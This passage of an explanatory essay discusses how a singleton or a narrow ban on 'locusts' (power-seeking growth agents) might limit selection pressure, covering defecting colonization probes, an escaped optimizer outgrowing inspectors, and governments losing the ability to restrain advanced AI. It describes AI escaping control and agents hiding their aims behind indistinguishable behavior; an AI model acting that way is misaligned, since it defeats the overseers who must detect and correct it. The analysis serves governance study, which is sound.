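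A singleton could reduce several of these risks by letting its regions govern themselves in different ways, a safeguard Bostrom suggests. But regions that devoted fewer resources to music would grow faster than the others, and selection would resume inside the singleton. The central authority would have to keep moving resources to the slower regions or limit how far the faster ones could expand.

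### Rivals beyond its reach

A singleton that taxes growth is safe only while it includes everyone who could threaten it. Bostrom notes that a world government on Earth would not count as a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilizations were within reach. Assadi credits Lukas Finnveden with pointing out that the problem returns whenever civilizations from two planets meet. A civilization that had limited its growth for a million years to protect its musicians could then face one that had spent that time growing.

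A singleton's own colonies could also break away. Bostrom proposed giving every colonizing probe a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws, including a law that the probe's descendants must have the same desire. The singleton would tighten its safety checks as technology improved, so that the chance of defection kept falling towards zero.

The chance that a probe defects has to fall faster than the colony grows. If one line of probes has a one-in-a-million chance of defecting in each generation, it has a 63% chance of defecting within a million generations. If the chance halves every generation, the total over all future generations is only about two in a million. But if the number of probes also doubles every generation, the expected number of defectors is the same in each generation, so the total grows without limit. Bostrom accordingly suggested that a singleton could postpone settling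 space until its methods of control were good enough, although waiting would be dangerous if a rival had already set out.

### A narrow ban on locusts

Civilization might need to forbid only the most dangerous kind of competitor: locusts, agents that value growth or power for its own sake. Carlsmith and Moorhouse discussed preventing locusts from arising or from becoming strong enough to outgrow everyone else. Moorhouse suggested that this might be much easier than racing against them later. Firms, artists and political parties could keep competing as they do now.

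Carlsmith told ForeCast that the most pessimistic people expect a ban like this to expand. Selection happens at every level, among ideas and departments as well as states, so ending it completely would take a "fractal totalitarianism". He replied that societies already allow most kinds of competition and restrict a few, such as violence. How far the restrictions would have to go depends on how often locusts arise and how quickly they spread.

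A narrow ban could be a better choice than a world government even if it protected value-rich agents less well from competition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unrestrained competition has a 30% chance of eliminating these agents. A world government cuts this to 5% but has a 20% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one of them happening is 24%. A narrow ban cuts the risk of elimination only to 15%, but has a 3% chance of leading to tyranny, for a combined risk of about 18%.

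It would be hard to decide who counts as a locust. Carlsmith regretted the word because it makes the agents sound like pests. He noted that agents vary in how much they value power for its own sake, and he wanted bargains to include all of them wherever possible. A value-rich agent that saves everything until the contest ends acts just like a pure optimizer until then, so inspectors could not tell the two apart by their behavior. They would have to examine what agents want, or else limit how fast anyone may grow. A growth limit would be easier to check, but it would also restrict the value-rich agents that are saving.

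Bostrom supported laws against building powerful AI systems with goals hostile to human values, but only as an addition to other measures, because value drift could still produce dangerous agents. The danger from such agents depends on how quickly they grow. If an escaped optimizer starts with a billionth of everyone else's wealth and its relative wealth grows by 1% a year, it needs about 2,100 years to match them, so even slow inspectors could find it in time. If its relative wealth doubles every month, it needs only 30 months.

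A ban may also become impossible to enforce if governments wait too long. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, for instance if the necessary hardware spread widely or a developer released a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett recommends taking inexpensive steps now to keep later restraint possible, because nobody may recognize the point of no return in advance. Governments could take these steps before agreeing on a definition of a locust.
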